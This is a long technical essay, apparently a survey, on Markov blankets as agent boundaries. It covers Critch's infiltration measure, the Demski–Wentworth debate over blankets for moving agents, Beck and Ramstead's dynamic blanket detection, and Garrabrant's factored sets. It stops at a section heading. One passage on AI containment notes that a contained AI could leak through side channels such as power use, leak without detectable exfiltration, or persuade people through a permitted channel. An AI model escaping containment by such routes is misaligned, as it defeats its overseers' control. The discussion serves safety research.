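Infiltration is hard to calculate in practice because the formula requires the full state of the organism and its environment. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) estimates a related quantity in a simulation of two chemicals that react, diffuse and form dividing spots. It takes the net flow of each chemical across a spot's edge as the blanket, and estimates how much information the inside and outside share given those two numbers. Such estimates get much worse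 as the number of variables grows, so the paper uses summaries of the inside and outside instead of the full chemical fields. It argues that summarising them can only hide dependence, so a positive result would not be an artefact of the lost detail. That is correct for the two sides, but simplifying the blanket can increase the measured dependence. The two total flows leave out where along the edge the chemicals crossed, and a fuller record of the edge might account for some of the remaining dependence.

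### Infiltration as a measure of harm

Critch hoped his definition would help with several problems in AI safety, and others have tried to build a criterion of harm on it. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* quotes a looser definition from Critch, in which a boundary is any approximate causal separation of regions in physical or abstract space. Skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border all count. Lakin often writes "membrane" instead, because people tend to take "boundary" to mean a social norm.

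*Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* proposes finding the membranes around people and then protecting them. It measures "membrane piercing" by infiltration across a Markov blanket, with low infiltration indicating that no piercing has occurred. If this worked, a designer could forbid an AI system to harm people without first writing down everything that people value. Davidad, who had about £50 million from the British government for a three-year AI safety research programme, has a similar hope. In his dialogue with Lakin, he says he ultimately wants to use boundaries to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. They agree that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that goods such as clean air and water would probably need separate rules.

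A more basic difficulty is that much of what injures an organism arrives through its passive boundary. Suppose a toxin binds to a cell's receptors and the receptors trigger a reaction that kills the cell. The toxin E changes P, and P then changes V. At each step the viscera depend only on V, A and P, so infiltration is zero. Infiltration is also zero when someone hears a lie or reads a message that persuades them to hand over their savings. Measuring the strength of the arrow E → V′ instead doesn't help, because there is no such arrow. Under both the probabilistic and the causal account, any influence that comes through P counts as legitimate.

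Moving the boundary outward, so that the receptors are part of the viscera, would change which inputs count as perception but would not separate the harmful ones from the harmless. The toxin would then act on the viscera directly, and infiltration would be positive. Infiltration would also be positive for nutrients, light and ordinary conversation, because they act on receptors too.

The opposite error is also easy to produce. Heat from a warm room reaches the organs whether or not any sense registers it, and a surgeon's knife goes through the skin. Davidad would like to have Critch's more ambitious boundary protocols, which let a person consent to a crossing, because without them an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon from operating. He says he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics.

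*«Boundaries», Part 3a* sketches such a protocol. Two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Information crosses both boundaries, but Critch does not call this a violation if each organism opened up because of its own decision rule and that rule continues to operate. His test is thus whether a crossing respects the decision rule, not whether infiltration is low. This test handles the surgeon well but the liar badly, because the victim's decision rule continues to operate throughout and the lie works by giving it a false input.

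Critch's requirement that organisms perpetuate themselves covers some of the remaining cases. A poisoned cell eventually loses its membrane, its surroundings then act directly on what is left of its interior, and infiltration rises. But by then the cell can no longer be saved, so a safety rule that relies on this rise would act too late. Lasting damage that leaves the boundary intact, such as indoctrination, may never raise infiltration. A good enough description of the person before the indoctrination would already include how they respond to it, so the decision rule's error need not grow either. Counting the change as damage requires restricting the decision rules to those under which the person stays recognisably the same, which again raises the question of what matters about a person.

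Lakin asks which violations of an agent's safety involve no piercing. Withholding food from someone who depends on it is one, because the harm comes from something not arriving. A comment on his dialogue with Davidad raises the question of how much of a toxin one person can give another before it is a violation, given that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide and many people serve alcohol. Measuring the information flow in bits doesn't settle this, because one bit is enough to record whether a lethal dose was present, while a room's changing temperature can carry many bits into the body and do no harm.

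Infiltration and exfiltration are better suited to the narrower task of containment, the first problem on Critch's list. Containment means confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through specified output channels. An engineer can treat those channels as the active boundary and look for exfiltration, which would indicate a side channel such as a pattern in the machine's power use. She would still need to intervene, because exfiltration, like infiltration, can be zero despite a leak if the leak carries only information already available from the rest of the world. Even without a side channel, the system could send a persuasive message through a permitted channel.

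## Can a Markov blanket follow an agent that moves?

Critch's measures of leakage require someone to specify which features of the world make up the viscera and the boundary. An engineer can do this once for a server in a rack. An animal is harder because the region it occupies changes and its route depends on what it senses. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, published in November 2023, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that Markov blankets therefore can't serve as agent boundaries. He later withdrew this general conclusion, but the argument, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat, still applies to blankets made of fixed nodes.

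### The grasshopper

Suppose a Bayesian network has one node for each small region of space at each moment, and each node records what is there. A modeller wants to mark off a grasshopper with a *structural blanket*, a Markov blanket made of fixed nodes that cut the graph in two. If the grasshopper sits still, the modeller can use the nodes just around it at each moment. If it walks steadily in a known direction, the modeller can still choose fixed nodes, using ones further along its path for later moments, because every moment has its own nodes.

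But suppose the grasshopper hops in one of two directions, depending on a stimulus. The network covers both possible hops, so the modeller has to choose one set of nodes for both. If the set includes both landing places, one of them will contain only air after the hop. If it includes neither, the grasshopper leaves the set when it hops.

With three cells in a row, one can check every option. At the first moment the agent is in the middle cell and receives a signal G, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It moves left if G = 0 and right if G = 1. At the second moment the middle cell is always empty, so including it can only add air. That leaves four candidate sets:

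| Cells in the set | If G = 0 | If G = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Misses the agent | Misses the agent |
| Left | Exactly the agent | Only air |
| Right | Only air | Exactly the agent |
| Left and right | The agent and an empty cell | The agent and an empty cell |

No set contains exactly the agent in both cases. Each of the three non-empty sets has a Markov blanket, as almost any set of nodes does, but the nodes inside it aren't always the agent.

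How much this matters depends on how predictable the agent is. If the signal were 1 99% of the time, the right-hand cell alone would be correct equally often. But errors accumulate over repeated moves. If the row is longer and the agent makes ten such moves in response to independent fair signals, any fixed route is correct in only one of 1,024 possible histories. A set certain to contain the agent after the tenth move needs 11 cells, ten of which will be empty.

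Demski calls it a mathematical error to draw the blanket after seeing which way the agent went, because a Markov blanket is a fact about the model's probabilities before anyone learns the values of particular variables. Once an observer knows the complete state of the world, she can learn nothing new about one variable from another, so every conditional mutual information is zero and any set of nodes is trivially a blanket. But an observer who learns only G knows where the agent is and not what is happening inside it, so the inside may or may not be independent of the outside.

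A different choice of nodes can also help. In Friston's soup, position was a property of each particle, so a blanket made of a fixed set of particles could move. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests treating the grasshopper's location the same way, so that a jump changes a property of the grasshopper and leaves the boundary as it was. A reply asked how an AI system would locate such properties. Demski similarly argues that anyone who could build a model with a node for each moment of the agent's life, wherever the agent happens to be, has already picked out the agent and doesn't need a blanket to find it. Using particles as nodes doesn't presuppose an agent, but animals exchange particles with their surroundings whenever they eat or breathe.

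### Blankets computed from the world's state

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A *general blanket* is any random variable, including one computed from many nodes, that makes the inside and outside conditionally independent. The state of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is, could be such a variable.

The three-cell world can show how this works. Suppose that a light outside is on (E = 1) or off (E = 0) with equal probability, regardless of the signal. After the agent has moved, its skin registers the light correctly 90% of the time, and its core copies the skin correctly 90% of the time. An empty cell has no skin or core, and its nodes read "empty". Now define

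S* = the skin's reading in the left cell if the agent is there, and in the right cell otherwise,

and define V* as the core's reading in the same way. If S* = 1, then V* = 1 with probability 0.9, whether the light is on or off and whichever cell the agent is in. S* is therefore a general blanket. Calculating it may require looking at either cell, but V* never refers to empty air.

This works less well if the agent has a memory and its core also stores the signal that determined where it went. An observer who knows S* can then work out the stored signal from the agent's position, so the inside and the outside share one bit given S*. Adding the position to the blanket makes them independent again. That seems reasonable, since the position results from the agent's own action, but it means "the state of the skin" may not be enough for an agent that remembers why it moved. Another comment on *Formalizing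 «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* includes the same distinction between structural and general blankets, along with an acknowledgment that references to a moving thing are tricky.

Demski accepted Wentworth's main point and added a note to his post saying that the argument had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. But he reported that Eisenstat was only somewhat satisfied, and he himself left open how to tell whether a boundary is a sense organ or a limb. A structural blanket consists of nodes in a causal graph, so the arrows show what acts on the agent and what the agent acts on. S* isn't a node, so it has no arrows. The definition of a general blanket requires only independence, which isn't enough to tell a sense organ from a limb, as the three graphs with identical probabilities showed.

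This matters most for Critch's definition, the main one Demski criticized. One participant in the discussion suggested recovering the inputs and outputs Critch needs by using a second, higher-level causal model whose variables and interventions correspond to those of the detailed model.

### Does one have to know where the agent is?

Wentworth also objected to his own reply. If nobody knows in advance where the agent will be, then presumably nobody knows which function of the model's variables is the blanket, and anyone who does know the function presumably already knows where the agent is. He thought the objection was basically correct. He still held that agent boundaries are Markov blankets, but thought the simplest version of the idea lacks some account of "where the agent is".

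Demski disagreed, arguing that a probabilistic model can assign probabilities to events without containing any particular list of variables. We can then define variables such as the temperature of the skin or the light falling on it. Someone might know that these variables form a Markov blanket without knowing where the skin is.

Demski seems right about location, since using S* doesn't require knowing which cell the agent is in. But using S* does require a rule that finds the agent in any state of the world, and Wentworth seems right that such a rule has to come from somewhere. Here the rule is to look for the cell that isn't empty, which would fail if someone put a stone in another cell.

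The Markov property gives little help in finding the rule, because "always look at the left cell" also fully satisfies conditional independence, even though that cell contains only air half the time. If the left cell's skin node is "empty", so is its core node, and if the agent is there, the core depends only on the skin. In both cases, once the skin is known, the rest of the world adds no information about the core. The general definition also accepts V* itself as a blanket, because an observer who knows V* can learn nothing more about it from anything outside.

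Allowing computed variables also makes the search much larger. Five yes-or-no nodes have only 32 subsets, but there are about 4.3 billion yes-or-no functions of their values. A researcher therefore needs a further reason to prefer one function to another.

Another participant argued that the definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* already allows the boundary to move, because Critch computes it from the world's state. His function could return a row of ones and zeros marking the regions that the boundary currently occupies. The participant added that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so one shouldn't expect to find an agent in a physical model without looking at the values of its variables. Demski asked how to define conditional independence if the choice of boundary variables depends on those values, and guessed that the proposal would turn out to be equivalent to Wentworth's. The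 two are equivalent in the three-cell world. The cell that S* refers to changes with the state, but S* is an ordinary random variable, so the usual definition of conditional independence applies to it.

### Patterns instead of variables

Researchers on artificial life had met the same problem in the Game of Life, where a small pattern called a glider crosses the grid as cells turn on ahead of it and off behind it, so no fixed set of cells is the glider. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, therefore represent an entity as a particular set of nodes together with their values. In the three-cell world, "agent in the middle, then on the left" and "agent in the middle, then on the right" are two such patterns, and neither contains any air. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) describes patterns like the glider as "degree of freedom traversing",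 because they occupy different variables at different times.

A pattern is a complete history, so it cannot turn out differently. Biehl and Polani therefore define its actions by comparing it with other patterns. An entity acts at time t if another possible entity occupies the same nodes at t, in the same surroundings, but differs from it at the next step. If the two occupy the same nodes at that step but with different values, the action is a *value action*. If they occupy different nodes, it is an *extent action*, such as moving, growing or shrinking.

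Whether the three-cell agent's move counts as an action therefore depends on whether the signal G is still present in the surroundings when the agent moves. If it is, the surroundings differ between the two cases, and the move doesn't count. If the agent read the signal earlier and the signal has since disappeared, the surroundings are the same, and going left or right is an extent action. This matches the intuition that a reflex is less of an action than a move that depends on something stored inside. However, Biehl and Polani leave the choice of which patterns are entities to a separate criterion, so their definitions can describe a moving agent only after that criterion has identified it.

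### Letting the labels change

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) try to identify a moving object from data. They reject the view that flames and organisms lack Markov blankets because their matter keeps changing, and attribute this view to the assumption that a blanket must consist of fixed components. They consider that assumption too strict, because it excludes every travelling wave, and also too permissive, because it counts any segment of an unlit fuse as an object.

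Allowing blankets to move makes the second problem worse, because a system then has vastly more blankets. Beck and Ramstead use Occam's razor to choose among them, preferring the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

Their model summarises a system with three small groups of numbers, which in the report's notation are e for the environment, b for the boundary and v for the interior. Each changes in steps, with random noise:

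- the next e depends on e and b;
- the next b depends on e, b and v;
- the next v depends on b and v.

The observed elements might be balls, particles or points along a fuse. At each moment, every element is labeled as environment, boundary or interior, and its measurements depend only on the group of numbers for that label. Labels can change over time, but an element can't pass directly from environment to interior or back, so a region that the grasshopper enters must become part of its boundary before it becomes part of its interior. This causes no problem if the recording has enough frames, because the grasshopper's skin reaches the region before its organs do.

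The algorithm starts without knowing the labels or the three groups of numbers. It estimates the labels from its current guess about the numbers, then the numbers from the labels, then the rules for how everything changes, and repeats. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score. A model scores better if it makes the data more probable and worse if it is needlessly complex.

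Beck and Ramstead say that conditional independence follows because e and v do not act on each other directly. But e and v can both act on b, so they can remain dependent even given b's whole history, as in Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's general equations. The model allows b to have separate sensory and active parts, which would avoid the problem, but doesn't require them. The lack of direct coupling between e and v does guarantee causal separation within the model, because changing e while b is held fixed does not affect v.

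### What the algorithm found

One test simulated a Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which five balls hang in a row and a ball that swings in at one end sends another out at the other. A static method based on the forces between the balls found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The dynamic method most often labelled the moving balls as the object, the resting balls as the environment, and the balls that briefly gained speed in a collision as the boundary, whichever side the movement was on. In its next most common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, and the balls swinging on the two sides were the object and the environment.

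In the more common solution, most of the time no ball is labelled as boundary, although the model's variable b still has a value. An observer can use that value in calculations, but at those times an experimenter can't test causal separation by holding the boundary fixed, because there is no boundary ball to hold.

The burning fuse is closer to Friston's candle. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames and recorded the fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along the fuse. The algorithm labelled the burning region as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, and it tracked both as they moved along the fuse. When a flame went out, both labels disappeared. This is good evidence that a blanket doesn't have to be made of the same matter from one moment to the next. In some runs the labels were odder, such as the burned section as the object and the region releasing heat as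 its boundary, but these runs had lower scores.

Another test used the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system in which a single point circles one centre for a while, then switches to another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. Because there is only one point, these labels distinguish stages of its motion rather than separate things.

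The last test used Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which scattered particles gather into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, an early and a late form of the membrane, and a loose and a tight form of the nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching labels. The algorithm treated a membrane that had changed its behaviour as a new object, while a biologist would probably call it the same membrane at a later stage.

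Beck and Ramstead say their approach removes the need for the user to specify arbitrary boundaries. It removes much of that need, but the user still decides how many objects the model may contain and how complicated each may be. For the cell, they also restricted the model so that it would be more likely to find objects confined to one place. Friston made a cruder choice of the same kind when he gave the soup eight internal particles.

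In the general model, the boundary's state affects how labels change, so what a grasshopper senses could influence where it goes. Eisenstat's argument depends on this link, but Beck and Ramstead also dropped it from the working version to make the calculations manageable. Their algorithm can follow a grasshopper through a recording, but it can't represent that the stimulus made it jump left. They warn that the algorithm can't be relied on for prediction, partly for this reason and partly because it treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise.

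### Agents or only objects?

A flame and a set of swinging balls are not agents, and the algorithm doesn't look for goals or decisions. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the algorithm to product design, notes that it finds whichever blanket the data support best, regardless of what that blanket is for. Beck and Ramstead consider a label good if it helps to predict and compress observations. They don't claim that the algorithm finds agents, or even that its labels have metaphysical significance.

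They do offer a way to classify the objects found. Two objects are of the same type if their boundaries behave the same way over time, whatever is inside them. If the boundary has separate sensory and active parts, its statistics include the probability of each action after each history of sensations, known in reinforcement learning as a *policy*. One could then ask whether an object's policy resembles an agent's. But the same statistics also give a "policy" for the environment, and the model treats the two sides symmetrically. In the fuse example, the environment's variables tracked the flame's position better than the flame's own variables did.

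A rock has a clear boundary too. *understanding agency through markov blankets* suggests that agents might be things that exchange a moderate amount of information with their surroundings, more than a rock does but less than pure noise would. The post doubts that this captures what is interesting about agency, and a flame would probably qualify. A commenter proposes looking at persistence instead. A hammer blow destroys a rock's boundary, while an injured person usually survives, because people act to keep their internal states within certain limits. This seems more promising, but it depends on how the system responds when disturbed, which a recording of undisturbed behaviour may not reveal.

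*Unsupervised agent discovery*, a December 2025 post with accompanying code, tries to find agents more directly. It accepts that a fixed set of raw variables can't form a blanket for a moving agent, and proposes using quantities that stay the same as the agent moves, found with methods such as slot attention, a technique for grouping parts of a scene into objects. The code doesn't do this yet. It groups fixed variables that share a lot of information, tests whether each group has a blanket up to some permitted leakage, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. In simulations with simple controllers, the method quickly merged agents into one when they interacted or shared resources. It also counted separate solar panels as a single agent when they all responded to the sun in the same way.

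## Who chooses the variables, and can one intervene on them?

Anyone who searches a recording for agents has already chosen which variables to record, and that choice can move the boundary. A simple world might have two cells, X and Y, each in state 0 or 1. X is 1 with probability 0.8, and Y copies X correctly 90% of the time. If X is the agent and Y is its surroundings, the two share about 0.36 bits of information, and changing X changes Y. An empty boundary between them therefore fails both the conditional independence and causal separation criteria.

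We can also describe the same world by X and Z, where Z = X xor Y is 1 when the copy is wrong. X and Z determine the state of both cells, just as X and Y did. Z equals 1 in 10% of cases whatever X is, so X and Z share no information. Setting X to a new value doesn't change how often Z is 1, because Y still copies X with the same error rate. Forcing an error doesn't change X either. If Z counts as the surroundings, both criteria accept an empty boundary, although nothing in the world has changed.

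### Parts and factors

Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, distinguishes two ways of dividing the world into an inside and an outside. A modeller can start from a list of objects, such as atoms or grid cells, and put some of them inside and the rest outside. Or she can start from the set of all possible world states and write it as a product, so that each state is a pair of an inside state and an outside state. Garrabrant called the first kind of division a "boundary" and the second a "frame". In the comments, Critch proposed calling them *parts* and *factors* instead, and Garrabrant agreed. Critch wanted to use "boundary" for both, because he thinks social boundaries are hard to describe in terms of particles but are often Markov blankets in a more abstract space.

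Every division into parts gives a division into factors, because the objects inside can be in any of their states whatever the state of the objects outside. But not every division into factors comes from a division into parts. The four states of the two-cell world are a product of X and Y, but also of X and Z, and of Y and Z, and Z is not the state of any cell. With more cells, almost none of the divisions into factors come from parts. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, counts 1,681 ways to write a set of eight states as a product, including the trivial way with a single factor. If the eight states are those of three two-state cells, only five of these ways come from grouping the cells. With four cells, only 15 of about 182 billion do.

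Garrabrant prefers factors mainly because a modeller is not usually given a world already divided into objects, and any division they are given may be wrong. He also sees finding atoms and finding agents as similar tasks, since both pick out interesting features of the world's state, so starting from a list of objects would assume half of the answer. He warns that this argument is weaker than it sounds. Another reason is that he wants to draw boundaries around some things that are not collections of atoms, such as algorithms and memes.

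Both kinds of division can be thin or thick. A thin boundary puts everything either inside or outside. With a thick boundary, the inside and the outside overlap, and the overlap is the boundary. In a row of three cells, for example, the inside might be cells 1 and 2 and the outside cells 2 and 3. The two sides have to agree about cell 2, but for any given state of cell 2, every state of cell 1 is compatible with every state of cell 3. Garrabrant's independence here requires only that these combinations be possible, however improbable, so it is much easier to satisfy than conditional independence. If cells 1 and 3 match 99% of the time whatever state cell 2 is in, they are strongly dependent, but every combination is still possible.

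### Inferring an order from independence

If the world doesn't come with variables, a researcher might hope to find them in the data. Garrabrant designed finite factored sets partly for this purpose. A *finite factored set* is a finite set of possible states together with a choice of factors. Each factor is a question about the state, such as "Is the first cell 0 or 1?", and every combination of answers picks out exactly one state. Any other variable is a function of the factors. Garrabrant then defines:

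- the *history* of a variable, which is the smallest set of factors that determines its value;
- *orthogonal* variables, whose histories have no factor in common;
- *before*, which holds between two variables if the history of the earlier one lies within the history of the later one, and holds strictly if the later history also contains something else.

Suppose the factors in the two-cell world are X and Z. Then the history of Y is {X, Z}, because calculating Y requires both. X is orthogonal to Z and strictly before Y.

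Factors must be independent under any probability distribution on a factored set, so one can think of them as separate sources of randomness. Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent under every such distribution. This is like Verma and Pearl's theorem about d-separation, but it applies to any variable one can calculate from the world's state. Conditional orthogonality has to account for common effects. For example, if two coins are independent factors and an observer learns that they match, each coin's history then includes both coins.

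Now suppose that a researcher has records of the two-cell world but doesn't know the factors. She finds that X is independent of Z and that Z varies. Garrabrant shows that this is enough to put X before Y:

1. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or of Z.
2. X and Z are independent. If this is not a coincidence, their histories don't overlap, so X's history lies within Y's.
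3. The same argument with X and Z exchanged puts Z's history within Y's.
4. Z varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's, so X is strictly before Y.

The graphs X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent, so she could not have learned this from d-separation. The errors reveal the direction because they are independent of X but not of Y. The copy is wrong about 3% of the time when Y is 1 and 31% of the time when Y is 0.

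Garrabrant suggests that the same reasoning could show which variables are natural. For example, a symbol might be either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. One could instead describe it by its number and whether it is "bleen", meaning either blue and 0, or green and 1. In Garrabrant's terms, colour and number are more primitive than bleen, because bleen's history contains both.

For the two-cell world, this favours X and Z over X and Y. That is not much help in finding an agent, because few people would regard Z, a copying error, as a cell's surroundings. More generally, if an agent perceives its environment, the two are dependent, so they can't both be factors. The method might identify independent sources of randomness, but a researcher would still have to decide which functions of them make up the agent.

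The method also depends on the absence of coincidences. If X were 1 exactly half the time, Y would be independent of Z as well, and the argument would put X before Y and Y before X. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an interview with Filan, Garrabrant acknowledges that neither his framework nor Pearl's handles probabilities such as one half well, because they produce independences that don't reflect any structure. He adds that the inference makes most sense for a trial one can repeat a huge number of times. By 2022 he had also given up on finding one true factorisation and expected to need several at once, with no finer factorisation that combines them.

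### Computed variables in the same model

Causal graphs can fail to represent a boundary variable that is computed from finer details. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem with an average, and the same argument applies to a membrane. Let M be the detailed state of the membrane, B an average calculated from it, and V an interior that responds only to B. Then V is independent of M given B, and also independent of B given M, because M determines B. Any graph that represented both independences by d-separation would also imply that V is independent of M and B together, which is false because V responds to B. So no graph with M, B and V as nodes can satisfy both the causal Markov condition and faithfulness.

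Factored space models, which restate the 2021 framework, avoid this by treating computed variables like any others. To turn a causal graph into a factored space, Garrabrant and colleagues introduce one factor for each node and each combination of its parents' values. The factor specifies what value the node would take in that case. The toy cell needs five:

- one for the nutrient;
- two for how the receptors would respond to scarce and to plentiful nutrient;
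- two for how the interior would respond to each state of the receptors.

The nutrient's history contains one of these factors, the receptors' history contains three, and the interior's contains all five. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for the nodes of the original graph, being "before" another node is equivalent to being its ancestor, and *structural independence* (their new name for orthogonality) is equivalent to d-separation. But structural independence also applies to variables that need not be nodes, such as sums, averages and the reading on a moving agent's skin.

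It also ignores independences that depend on exact probabilities. If two coins are both fair, the first is independent of their xor, but not structurally independent of it, because the xor's history includes the first coin. A 51% bias in the second coin would make the first coin and the xor dependent, but they would share only about 0.0003 bits, so a researcher would need a lot of data to notice. Garrabrant and colleagues put the bias in the first coin, which would leave the two independent.

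Garrabrant wrote *Boundaries vs Frames* before Critch made the distinction between active and passive boundaries central. He later added a limitation that matters for agents, which is that the ontology of factored sets "does not have space for expressing the direction of entanglement". Orthogonality is symmetric, so a thick boundary defined by it could carry influence in either direction. The order of histories supplies some of the missing information. In the toy cell, the nutrient comes before the receptors and the receptors before the interior, as one would expect in perception. But when an agent and its surroundings keep acting on each other, each side's present soon enters the history of the other's future. The order then shows that influence went both ways, but not which part of the boundary carried it. Factored space models define the order in the same way.

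### Setting a computed variable

In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant says that one can view a factored set as a theory of intervention, in which an experimenter changes the answer to one question and leaves the others alone. This is clear enough for a factor, but if a variable depends on several factors, the theory doesn't specify which of them the experimenter should change.

The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines illustrate this problem with total cholesterol, which in their example is the sum of a low-density component that raises the risk of heart disease and a high-density component that lowers it. Raising the total by ten units could increase the risk, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much each component changes. An instruction to set total cholesterol to 200 therefore doesn't specify an experiment.

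Even the direction of influence between computed variables can be ambiguous. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give an example with four quantities, which one can read as an agent with one sense and one limb. The inner quantity V₁ copies the outer quantity E₁, as in perception, and the outer quantity E₂ copies the inner quantity V₂, as in action. A researcher might describe this world only by the average of the outer quantities and the average of the inner ones. If she raises the outer average by changing E₁, the inner average rises too, but if she raises it by changing E₂, the inner average stays the same. Raising the inner average affects the outer one only if she does it by changing V₂. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the causal direction between the averages depends on both the system and which actions are available.

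One proposal defines causal direction using a list of *elementary* actions. Under this definition, X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X while preserving the way Y depends on X, or leaves X alone and changes that dependence.

One of their examples uses two variables computed from a hutch of rabbits, the total amount of food eaten and the amount eaten per rabbit. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits raises only the total, while an appetiser raises both, so the amount per rabbit is the cause. When food is short, the appetiser has no effect, and adding rabbits lowers only the amount per rabbit. Supplying more food raises both, so the total is now the cause. The causal direction between two computed variables can therefore reverse when conditions change.

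Under the same definition, if X and Y are unrelated switches and the elementary actions are flipping one switch at a time, neither switch causes the other. But if someone describes the switches by X and Z, where Z records whether they differ, then X causes Z, because flipping the first switch changes both X and Z, while flipping the second changes only Z. Describing the switches this way creates an influence, although the same change of variables removed one in the world where Y copied X.

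A deeper disagreement concerns variables that are perfect copies of each other. Garrabrant calls his position *variable non-realism*, the view that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. He thinks it makes no sense to ask which of two copies a third variable responds to. Janzing and Garrido Mejia think the question makes sense if some available action can separate the two, as with the receptors that copied the nutrient level exactly.

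The two positions are closer than they seem, because even for Garrabrant the receptors and the nutrient are different variables if the modeller includes states in which they differ. But a modeller who knows only the states that have occurred would leave those out, so could not represent what happens when someone tampers with the receptors.

### Matching interventions across levels

A *causal abstraction* addresses the ambiguity by relating a detailed causal model to a simpler one whose variables are functions of the detailed variables. It specifies which interventions on the detailed model correspond to which interventions on the simpler one. The simpler model is sound if intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the result always gives the same probabilities as making the corresponding intervention directly in the simpler model.

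According to Janzing and Garrido Mejia, Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) require that detailed interventions that amount to the same high-level intervention have the same effects on the other high-level variables. Total cholesterol fails this requirement unless the model restricts how one may raise it. Beckers and Halpern (2019) argue that different levels of abstraction call for conditions of different strength, but Janzing and Garrido Mejia think the effect of changing a high-level variable in real life often depends so much on how one changes it that even a weak valid condition is hard to find.

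Causal abstraction works better for a moving agent. In the earlier three-cell world, a signal sends the agent left or right, and S* is the reading on its skin, wherever it is. S* is not a node in the detailed graph, so that graph left open whether S* was a sense organ or a limb. Suppose an experimenter can set S* by finding the agent and changing its skin, as a biologist might with an electrode attached to an animal. If she sets S* to 1, the core reads 1 with probability 0.9 in either cell, and the light outside is still on half the time. If she turns on the light instead, S* is 1 with probability 0.9. These results match a simple high-level model, E → S* → V*, so S* is a sense organ.

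The causal test also rejects the rule "always look at the left cell", which conditional independence accepted. Suppose the experimenter keeps the skin reading in the left cell at 1, if necessary by putting a loose patch of skin there. If the signal sends the agent left, there is a core behind that skin, and the core reads 1 with probability 0.9, but if the signal sends the agent right, there is no core there. So the signal affects the inside even with the boundary held fixed. S* passes the test because the signal changes where the agent is but not how its core responds to its skin.

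However, the experimenter's interventions have to follow the agent. If she could set the skin reading only in the left cell, she would set S* half the time and miss the agent otherwise, so her action would not correspond to any single setting of S*. Causal abstraction can therefore assign inputs and outputs to a computed boundary only after someone has supplied a rule for finding the agent.

The other requirement is that every permitted way of setting the boundary has the same effect on the inside, and real boundaries often fail it. Closing potassium channels and opening sodium channels can both raise a neuron's voltage by the same amount, but opening sodium channels also lets in sodium. If the model of the interior includes sodium concentration, voltage alone is too coarse a boundary. Adding the state of the channels would help. A boundary that included the state of every molecule would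 remove all ambiguity, but it would no longer be a summary. A modeller has to find a level of detail in between by experiment, and there may not be one that is simple and still meets the requirement. A computed boundary that meets both requirements can have causal properties as definite as those of a node.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that people need separate models for different levels because a single causal graph can't represent variables that determine one another. A factored space can include both the detailed state and the summary, which makes their relationship easier to describe. But the experimenter still has to decide whether to open the sodium channels or close the potassium ones.

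### Moving the line between actor and system

An experiment also requires a distinction between the system and whoever acts on it. Suppose a technician opens a valve that adds nutrient to a dish, and the nutrient changes the state of a cell's receptors. Opening the valve is an intervention on the nutrient if the model includes the nutrient, and on the receptors if it doesn't.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove a result about such changes and call it *boundary consistency*. A mechanism in a causal graph is the probabilities of one variable given its parents. If an action changes only one mechanism, and a modeller then drops some variables from the graph, the action still changes at most one mechanism in the smaller graph, provided that no dropped variable is a common cause of two remaining ones. A dropped variable counts as a common cause here only if it reaches both of them through paths that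 avoid the other remaining variables. They compare this result to Heisenberg's view that, in quantum physics, one can move the line between the apparatus and the system it measures.

A leak violates the condition. If nutrient also enters the cell's interior directly, it is a common cause of the receptors and the interior, and a model that omits it has to treat one turn of the valve as two simultaneous interventions. If the cell is sealed and the nutrient affects it only through the receptors, the modeller can safely leave the nutrient out. But even a sealed cell has many receptors, and the nutrient affects all of them, so the condition holds only if the model combines them into a single variable. Using the receptors' joint state as that variable avoids the ambiguity of a summary such as their average.

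Boundary consistency covers dropping variables but not redefining them, so it doesn't justify replacing X and Y with X and Z. It also takes the list of elementary actions as given. Janzing and Garrido Mejia's best guide to which actions are elementary is how much each one requires. In one of their examples, a child releases a ball on a ramp, and a sensor measures its speed further along. An older child might release the ball from higher up, which changes the starting positions but not how speed depends on them. Moving the sensor changes that dependence but not the starting positions. To change the distribution of speeds while preserving what can be inferred about the starting position from each speed, someone would have to change both the child's behaviour and the sensor in precisely matched ways. They accept that the explanation for why some actions are more elementary than others must come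 from outside their framework.

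## Can experiments find where an agent ends?

A researcher who has chosen her variables and knows how to set each of them can look for an agent by experiment. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) start with a known agent and test which parts of the world its actions can change. Neither method directly tests what is part of the agent.

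### Systems that would adapt

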